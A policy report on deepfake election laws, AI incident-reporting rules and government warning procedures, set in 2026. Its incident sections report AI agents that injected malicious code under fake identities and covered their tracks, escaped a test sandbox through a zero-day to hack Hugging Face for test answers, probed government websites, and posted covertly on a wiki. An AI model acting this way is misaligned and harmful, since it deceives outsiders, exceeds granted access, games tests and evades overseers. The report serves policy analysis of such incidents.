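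Since 2019, the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* has made it a crime to create a deepfake video and get it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must have been made to deceive and must appear to show a real person doing something that never happened. The law does not cover still pictures or cloned voices without video.

The biggest gap comes from another provision, the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*, under which this part of the code does not apply to "a candidate for an office of the federal government". Read narrowly, this exempts federal candidates but not other people who make deepfakes of them. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* takes the broader view that the whole US Senate race falls outside the law.

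Texas lawmakers tried to tighten the rules in 2025. In *H.B. No. 2795*, Talarico proposed removing the 30-day limit, and he became a target of deepfakes the following year. A separate bill to require labels passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune.

A prosecution might fail even in a state race. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), Texas's highest criminal court struck down a related offence that punished people for lying about where a campaign message came from. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) explains that the defendant, a Democratic activist, had allegedly sent text messages that posed as Republican candidates. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that under this ruling a proposed Texas ban on deceptive AI pictures, audio and text would also be struck down. The existing deepfake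 offence is narrower than that proposal, but it also punishes deceptive speech meant to influence an election.

### Why a court struck down California's ban

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech, including some deliberate lies, so American lawmakers have less room to regulate it than European ones. The leading test of that limit began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California said such videos should be illegal and signed two deepfake bills that September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

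One of the laws, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes that showed candidates doing or saying things they hadn't, if the fakes were likely to harm the candidates' reputations or electoral chances. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state had to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and had chosen the least restrictive way to achieve its aim.

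Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason. He agreed that deepfakes can mislead voters and cited the robocall that imitated Joe Biden and urged people not to vote. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to, for several reasons:

- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, so it favoured one viewpoint.
- It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", whereas defamation and fraud laws usually require proof of actual harm.
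- Anyone who received a fake could sue, even someone it hadn't injured, which invited malicious lawsuits.
- Its terms were too vague for speakers to know what was illegal.

The law let satirists publish if they added a disclaimer, but Kohls's lawyers say the required text was too large to fit on his videos. Mendez also found that this requirement was an undue burden. His finding doesn't make every label unconstitutional. American courts have long upheld rules that make political ads name their sponsors, and a short notice on a paid ad is a lighter burden than a large label on a satirical video.

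Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive a legal challenge. California could ban provably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or lies that actually intimidate voters. Such a ban would cover a fake announcement that polling stations had closed, but not a false accusation against a candidate. The state could also allow lawsuits only by candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods.

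The weakest part of the ruling is its reliance on corrections. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs' expert, who said tools such as X's Community Notes already worked at scale, over California's expert, who said deepfakes spread too fast to counter. Research on the notes supports California's expert on speed, because a typical note appears more than 15 hours after the post. But even if corrections are too slow, the law still has other defects.

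### Why California couldn't order platforms to act

California's second law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in the state to let users report deceptive election media, to answer each report within 36 hours, and to remove or label any prohibited content within 72 hours. Candidates and officials could sue a platform that didn't comply.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez ruled against this law too, on 5 August 2025. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He reasoned that removing and labelling posts are decisions publishers make, so a state can't punish a platform for how it makes them. He didn't decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. That matters because Congress could amend Section 230, but it can't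 override the First Amendment by passing a law.

*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) points out that officials could sue a platform for removing too little but nobody could sue it for removing too much, so a cautious platform would also take down legal posts. X Corp. has an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but Mendez accepted the point. California had argued that the law left platforms no discretion, but a moderator would have to work out what each of the at least 866 people who counted as candidates for 2026 had really said.

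California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The state has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects.

### What Washington has done

In September 2026 Axios described federal legislation on political deepfakes as essentially nonexistent. A bipartisan bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban knowingly using AI-faked recordings of federal candidates to deceive voters or seek donations. Gerbo (2026) reported in May that the bill, introduced in 2025, was still in committee in both chambers. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to start writing rules on AI ads, according to Digital Watch.

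The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state deepfake laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. If Congress overrode them without passing a national rule, voters would have even less protection than the current patchwork provides.

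### Making platforms manage the risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. It lists clearly marking deepfakes as one such step, but it doesn't ban political deepfakes. The Commission judges a platform's whole system rather than whether a particular post should have been removed.

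This approach avoids some of the problems that defeated California's laws, but it is slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and did not publish preliminary findings on scam ads, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures, until 3 December 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it can issue a final decision and a fine only after it has let Meta inspect the file and reply and has consulted a board of national regulators. The case concerns fraud, but an election case would follow the same steps. The Commission can order temporary measures sooner if there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

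In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA. It fined X €120 million because anyone could buy a "verified" checkmark, its ad archive was inadequate and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026. X could fix all three breaches without removing anyone's opinions, although American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. The fine didn't punish X for letting propaganda spread, but better ad archives and data access could help researchers find covert campaigns.

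TikTok's case is less advanced. The European Commission (2026) said in its November news summary that it had preliminarily found the company in breach. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), the findings concern the "For You" feed, which recommends videos to users. The Commission had opened a case over TikTok's handling of election risks nearly two years earlier, after Romania annulled a presidential vote. A preliminary finding is not a final ruling and carries no fine.

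Britain's Online Safety Act applies more narrowly, to illegal content. Foreign interference is one of the crimes that platforms must give priority, so the Act could cover a covert Russian campaign. But a moderator would need reasonable grounds to infer that a foreign state was involved, which is difficult in the campaign's first hours. The Act would usually not cover a misleading video from a British political party. Ofcom issued its first fines in 2025 to a message board that ignored its information requests and to pornography sites that lacked proper age checks, and none was for political manipulation.

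### Two videos under the same rules

Russian operators posted the covert fake video of Talarico's former pupil on 20 October 2026, two weeks before election day. The Republican Senate committee had released a deepfake of Talarico in March, with the committee's logo and a faint "AI GENERATED" label. The table below applies each law to both videos. Except for the Texas law and the federal bill, it assumes that each video targeted a candidate in the place where the law applies.

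| Rule | Covert Russian fake | Party's labelled deepfake | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas deepfake offence | Fits the time limit and the definition, but concerns a federal race | Federal race, too early, and the label weakens proof of intent | Prosecution, probably after the vote |
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | Doubtful, because it shows an accuser and not the candidate | Possibly illegal during the protected period before an election | Whenever a court acts |
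| California's AB 2655 (blocked) | Doubtful, for the same reason | X might have to remove or label it | 72 hours after a report |
| Proposed federal act | Apparently not covered | Possibly, especially the invented remarks | Whenever a court acts |
| EU AI Act | Its makers must disclose the fake, but are unlikely to | The committee must label it clearly | At first viewing; any fine comes later |
| EU political ad rules | If someone paid, the foreign sponsor is banned | The committee must publish details of the ad | 48 hours for complaints in the last month |
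| EU Digital Services Act | X must reduce the risk and act on reports of illegal content | X must consider deepfakes in its risk assessment | No fixed number of hours |
| UK Online Safety Act | X must act if it can infer foreign interference | Usually nothing | Swiftly, once X knows |
| China's labelling rules | User, AI service and platform all have labelling duties | The same | At posting |

The California laws and the federal bill concentrate on faked candidates, so they fit the party's video better than the Russian one, in which a faked private citizen told the lie about Talarico. Someone could argue that a false accusation also "portrays" the candidate, but a court that had just found the law vague would be unlikely to read it that broadly. The Texas definition covers any real person, so it fits the Russian video better in this respect, but Talarico was running for a federal office.

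Other American laws could apply to the people behind the Russian fake. Foreigners may not spend money to influence US elections, and both Talarico and his former pupil could sue for defamation. But they would first have to identify the operators and then bring them before an American court. Section 230 would probably block a defamation suit against X.

Even a law that covered the video might have been too slow. X suspended the original account late on the second day, well within AB 2655's 72-hour deadline. That deadline would have expired on 23 October, when one post about the accusation had already passed 1.3 million views. The DSA might have helped more if X had prepared, for example by limiting recommendations of unverified accusations during voting.

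The party's deepfake raises a different question, because its sponsor is known and most of the words are Talarico's own. Under Article 50, a regulator could ask whether viewers would notice the label, which even the forensics expert Hany Farid missed at first. Even with a perfect label, viewers would not know which remarks the committee had made up. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* reports that a community note on X identified the video as a deepfake that used Talarico's real past statements. An experimental AI contributor had proposed the note.

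### What critics and supporters want

The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (March 2026) urged the appeals court to uphold the rulings against California. Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the critics' main argument, that people can answer false speech with more speech and that government shouldn't decide what is true in a political debate. The California cases strengthen this argument. The state's own lawyers couldn't say whether Kohls's parody broke the law, and politicians have an interest in suppressing jokes about themselves.

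Supporters of deepfake laws argue that rebutting a deepfake takes time. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a consumer group's list of state bills, warns that a deepfake could appear hours before a vote, too late for anyone to debunk it. It also says that deepfake laws have had bipartisan support in every state that has passed one. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), filed by the privacy group EPIC, defended AB 2839. According to Mendez's ruling, EPIC compared the law with existing bans on impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further.

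The Talarico videos are better evidence for the supporters' concern about timing than for the bans. A fact-checker reached the real former pupil within a day, but the video kept spreading for at least a week. A ban would mostly have deterred parties, broadcasters, satirists and other speakers whom American courts can reach, while the operators in Russia would have had little to fear.

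## Which incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about a harmful event within a set time. Some laws place this duty on victims of cyberattacks, and others on developers of AI models.

Reports can help an authority warn other possible victims, count incidents and hold organisations to account. Warnings have to arrive within hours, even if they are rough, while accountability requires details of what went wrong, which can take weeks to establish. Reliable counts require everyone to use the same definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions of a reporting system, starting with its policy goal. It defines incidents more broadly than most current rules do, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't).

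### What the rules require

| Rule and status in late 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, an EU directive for organisations in important sectors; in force through national laws | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National response team or regulator | What the authorities choose to release |
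| CIRCIA, a US law for critical infrastructure; final rule pending | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Anonymised summaries |
| SB 53, California's law for frontier AI developers; in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
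| RAISE Act, New York's similar law; takes effect in January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly reports |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI; applies to developers that signed it | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing automatically |

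Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but most American companies still don't have to report incidents under it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still under White House review on 10 November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after the law passed.

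CISA's new voluntary form records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's methods in MITRE ATT&CK terms. Such reports could produce better counts of attacks, but probably not of AI-assisted ones, because victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. To estimate the share of attacks that used AI, an authority would have to match victims' reports with AI companies' records.

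California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. It must be one of the following:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
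2. A catastrophic risk becomes real, causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

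Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt. The reports can also contain little detail, since the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets developers amend their reports if they learn more but doesn't require them to.

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (the most capable models) to report serious incidents without undue delay.

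### A Russian spying campaign

In the case of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation that used Claude to rebuild its malware, the victims would have most of the reporting duties. An EU government ministry whose mail was stolen would probably have to send an early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours of discovering the theft, if it was significant. But NIS2 exempts public bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement, including prosecution. The group copied mail from a prosecutor's office and a military education institute, among others, and both might be exempt even if they are in the EU. The directive does not cover victims in Ukraine, which is outside the EU.

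Victims also can't report a theft they haven't noticed. The group exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to access people's live video, according to Anthropic, and some of those people may still not know.

Anthropic could see more than 20 of the group's targets at once, so it was better placed than any single victim to warn the others. But SB 53 would not have required it to report anything to California, because nobody is known to have died or been injured, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic. Even if the damage had exceeded $1 billion, the law might not have required a report, because California's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here a person chose the targets.

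The EU code fits the campaign better because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks involving a developer's model. It's debatable whether this covers a customer's attack on someone else or mainly breaches of the developer's own systems. Anthropic doesn't name the authorities it shared intelligence with, so outsiders can't tell whether it filed a formal report.

### The Malaysian voter platform

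None of the rules in the table would clearly have required a report about GTG-84005, the platform built to manipulate Malaysian voters. Anthropic describes no break-in, so there was no hacked organisation to report one. The American AI laws wouldn't apply either, however many voters the platform reached, because damage to an election doesn't count as death, injury or property loss.

The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, but they only have to report an incident if it leads to one of the harms on a separate list. The harm on that list closest to manipulation is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Those laws would generally not protect voters in Malaysia. If the platform had profiled German voters by religion, the developer might have had to report the incident within 15 days, because EU data protection law restricts the use of data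 about religion.

Malaysia's authorities had to ask Anthropic for details after it had published the case. A reporting duty for influence operations could rely on evidence a developer already has, such as hundreds of fake accounts run by one customer before an election. It wouldn't have to require proof that anyone changed their vote, which is rarely possible to get. Lawmakers would still have to word the rule carefully so that companies don't have to report ordinary campaign work to the government.

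### AI agents that nobody told to attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking skills on a simulated network when some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

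In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and material it left behind. According to OpenAI, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved a login token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

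Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but they hadn't been forbidden to use outside websites. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm from the activity. It notified GitHub, where the agent had submitted the code, and other affected parties. It also published its findings and planned an outside review.

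The rules in the table would probably not have required any of this. AISI isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it. Anthropic is one, but the agent deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic. The attack also failed, so it caused none of the harms listed in the EU code. Other testers would still want to hear quickly about a near miss like this, in which the safeguard was one alert maintainer.

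OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September 2026 concerned its own agents. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to its systems.

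Transluce, an AI research lab, reported a more worrying event the same day. Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unsanctioned activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI.

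If the attack on the Education Department had succeeded, the department would have had to tell CISA. OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it also met a definition in an AI law. An AI company can see which of its agents caused an incident, so if only the victims report, it could be that nobody connects attacks on different agencies.

The same gap exists even when an attack succeeds. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access escaped a test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

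Arnold and Llerena conclude that SB 53 arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide this from OpenAI. The test measured hacking skills and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the attack caused no injuries and only limited financial loss. A developer may have to investigate before it knows whether an incident meets these conditions, even though the purpose of a report is to provide that kind of information.

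Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, has said that the law should have covered the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked OpenAI for its logs of the July incidents and complained in September that it hadn't released them, but an individual member can't issue a subpoena.

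### What voluntary channels collect

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lets its members exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and flaws in AI models. This can help one company recognise an attacker whom another has banned. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't use them to count cases or hold a member to account.

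Companies in sectors such as banking and health care run information-sharing and analysis centres. Members share warnings and indicators of compromise, the kind of technical detail that Anthropic's GTG-1002 report left out. These centres could have spread such details about GTG-20006 quickly. They are less suited to political manipulation, because it targets voters, candidates and activists, who don't belong to them.

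The AI Incident Database is public and collects mainly press reports, which anyone can submit. It groups reports about the same event, so its 34 reports on the Chinese espionage campaign GTG-1002 count as one incident. These reports are not all independent evidence. For example, EdTech Innovation Hub's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign using Claude Code* (2025) largely retells Anthropic's own account.

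The OECD runs a similar monitor and uses AI to help classify news stories. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because the harm had already happened. Databases like these can preserve evidence and show researchers what kinds of failure occur, but they include only incidents that a journalist, company or victim has made public.

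OpenAI began publishing reports about its own models' misbehaviour in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which cases the company will disclose and what each report will contain, and was released with six reports covering the previous six months. Earlier that month, OpenAI had faced criticism over agents that used a German programming wiki as an unauthorised message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) dates the activity to May and says the agents kept posting after the site's administrator began deleting their pages. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the activity for weeks. The framework should make such delays less likely, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

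### The case against reporting more

Companies may fear that a report will be used against them in court or by a regulator. Lawmakers can reduce this risk without excusing the underlying conduct. For example, CIRCIA bars lawsuits over the filing of a report, but people harmed by a breach can still sue over the breach itself. Under the present voluntary arrangements, Arnold and Llerena expect companies that disclose incidents to face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A duty to report that covered every large developer would reduce this disadvantage.

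Over-reporting is a more serious problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) explains that an American utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements.

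Incidents involving AI agents could lead to even more reports than companies file now. OpenAI told NPR that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, in which agents read public web pages to answer questions. If it had to report every unexpected visit, an attempted hack could get lost among thousands of harmless entries. A better rule would require a report when an agent tries, without authorisation, to get past a login, deceive an outsider or change someone else's system. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the attempt on the Education Department and the fake identities in the AISI test, but not an agent that only read Census data. Developers could report minor cases together every few months and send a short notice about urgent ones, with details to follow.

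Reports can also leak, which is dangerous if they describe an unfixed flaw. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public could learn that an investigation is under way and who is running it, while only the people working on a fix would see how to reproduce the attack. The risk of leaks justifies limiting what officials publish, but it is a weak reason to withhold reports from them entirely.

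Incident reports are useful only if someone reads them. In September 2026, CISA was trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while it finished the CIRCIA rule (Geller, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident that developers report. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to triage this information among the state's main early choices (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026). SB 53 lets the office pass reports on to other authorities, which matters because a state emergency agency is unlikely to have many people who can judge how an AI agent escaped a test. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of how they use AI internally, even though federal security agencies may be best placed to act on them.

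## How do security and election agencies warn and respond?

An agency that discovers an influence operation has to decide whom to tell, often within hours and before it knows who is responsible.

| Choice | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Protects secret sources and gives a false claim no extra audience | The claim spreads unanswered, and voters may later learn that officials knew |
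| Warn the target | Gives a candidate time to prepare a reply or secure accounts | A vague warning may be useless, and the candidate may publicise it for advantage |
| Tell platforms | Can get fake accounts removed quickly | Officials may seem to be ordering censorship |
| Tell the public | Reaches voters directly and can discredit the operation | Repeats the claim and may look partisan |

An agency may know about an operation only from an informant or an intercepted message. If it publishes the details, the operators can work out how it discovered the operation, but without those details the public can't check the agency's claims.

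Vague warnings can also do harm. Before the 2020 election, the FBI told technology companies to watch for Russian leaks of hacked material. That October, the *New York Post* published a story based on files from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, and Facebook reduced the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers to review it. The story was not Russian disinformation, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the company shouldn't have demoted it.

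An official warning about a false claim can spread the claim further, and the risk depends on how many people have already seen it. Repeating a claim that only 200 people have seen mostly helps whoever invented it. But the false accusation against James Talarico had reached a large audience within three days, so a warning at that point would have added little to its reach and would have given chatbots a reliable source to cite.

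### The American procedure

The United States adopted a written procedure for these decisions in 2019, as C4ISRNET (2019) reported. Officials had to avoid amplifying an operation or "re-victimizing" its targets, according to The Fulcrum. A later version, ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and has three stages:

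1. Specialists from several intelligence agencies judge whether the intelligence is credible.
2. Senior officials consider whether to recommend a private or a public warning. The FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivers private ones.
3. For a public warning, cabinet secretaries and the heads of the main security agencies decide whether to issue it, what kind to issue and which agency will do so.

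Officials deciding whether to issue a warning weigh the risk to secret sources, how specific the information is and whether a warning would make the operation less effective. They must not consider party politics, but most of the people at the last stage owe their jobs to the president, whose allies may be on the ballot. The published overview sets no deadline.

Federal agencies could still act quickly. In October 2024, according to Newsday, they quickly identified a video of ballots being ripped up in Pennsylvania as Russian disinformation. That case was fairly easy because election staff know what their own ballots look like, but they have no special knowledge of events outside their work, such as what happened in a Texas classroom in 2012.

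### What the United States cut, and why

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI task force that had investigated covert foreign influence since Russia's interference in 2016 (Daily Herald's *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference*). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, and forced out its regional election specialists. Kathy Boockvar, Pennsylvania's former top election official, told Michigan Public (2025) that CISA's regional officers and the FBI task force had been a "tremendous support".

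The Foreign Malign Influence Center was the main office for combining intelligence on these operations and led the warning procedure. Congress established it in 2019 and it opened in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scaled it back and moved its work to other offices.

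The administration's main reason was alleged censorship. In 2020, CISA forwarded election officials' complaints about false posts to platforms, and conservatives argued that a company would treat such a message from the government as an order. Republicans made a similar case against the centre, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. Officials also complained of mission creep. Kristi Noem, who became homeland security secretary, told senators that CISA had strayed far from its job of protecting networks.

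The laptop story shows that the censorship complaint has some basis, but the courts haven't settled it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that government pressure caused the platforms' decisions about their posts. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had violated anyone's rights.

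Critics reply that the centre wasn't partisan. Just Security notes that the centre went to great lengths to explain that Iran wanted to undermine Donald Trump's campaign. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that moving the centre's duties elsewhere has fragmented the work. A more basic objection is that the cuts went well beyond contact with platforms. CISA also stopped offering many states emergency exercises and test attacks on their systems. These services don't censor anyone, and the government could have kept them even if it stopped flagging posts.

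### Weaker contact before the midterms

By July 2026 the administration was trying to rebuild some of what it had cut. *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez) reports that CISA was reassigning staff as liaisons to election officials. A CISA official told congressional aides that the agency had too few people to provide its normal help before the vote.

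CISA published its election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before election day. The 13-page document covered software flaws, hacked voter databases and bomb threats but named no specific 2026 threat from Russia, Iran or China, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026).

States replaced what federal support they could. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms to test its systems. A network for sharing warnings between election offices, once federally funded, became a paid subscription with uneven membership across 44 states. Some Republican officials saw no crisis. Iowa's secretary of state said his office had learned to run its own exercises, and West Virginia's secretary of state hired a former CISA official.

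States can't buy secret intelligence. In January, election officials told CNN (2026) that they didn't know whether the FBI and CISA would continue their classified briefings. Two days before the election, CNN, which had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts, reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that cooperation with companies was weakening too.

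These are experts' and officials' judgements, not measurements of how many warnings failed to arrive. Even so, the public record contains little about the Talarico video. In March, Gabbard told senators that intelligence had so far shown no foreign threat to the midterms. By October, a classified report described Russian efforts, but voters learned of it from two Democratic lawmakers. Shalev found no agency that had publicly named Russia.

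The cuts may explain the lack of a warning, but officials could also have decided against issuing one. The Record reports that ODNI had told congressional aides it would keep following the notification procedure.

A public warning might not have been believed anyway. CNN reports that some state officials had become so suspicious of the administration that even a routine FBI invitation alarmed them. Senior Democrats were preparing for Trump to allege foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results (News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026)). Voters who see an agency as partisan may not believe its warnings, however good its evidence.

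### Canada's high threshold

In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants and, if possible, one person from outside government handles threats during general election campaigns under the *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*. The panel decides by consensus. Before a public announcement, it must tell the prime minister and the other party leaders, and give them all the same information. After the election, it publishes a report on its decisions.

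The panel considers how badly an incident could damage the election or trust in its result, and how confident officials are in the evidence. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* adds practical factors, including the claim's reach, whether someone has already debunked it and how close election day is. None of these factors has a numerical threshold, so the panel keeps wide discretion.

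An official told a public inquiry that the government deliberately set a high threshold for public warnings because a warning can disrupt a campaign (CJME). National Observer reports that the panel was meant to go public only as a last resort and preferred to leave debunking to journalists and civil society groups. The panel issued no warning in 2019, 2021 or 2025, according to CIGI's *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*.

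The lack of a warning in three elections could mean that nothing serious happened or that the threshold for issuing one is too high. The case of Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, suggests that a national threshold can miss local harm. False claims about him circulated on the Chinese app WeChat in 2021, and he lost his seat. The inquiry later found it possible, but not certain, that the claims had affected the local result.

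In 2025 Canada added a milder option, weekly media briefings throughout the campaign. At one, officials described a WeChat operation about Prime Minister Mark Carney and linked it to China. The Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025) says that none of the incidents threatened a free and fair vote and that journalists mostly welcomed the briefings. Regular briefings make each disclosure less dramatic, so officials can speak earlier without implying that the election is in danger.

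### France and Moldova

France's Viginum has existed since 2021 and works under the prime minister's national security secretariat. It investigates foreign operations using only publicly accessible data and can't order a platform to remove anything. In May 2025 it published an analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the Talarico video.

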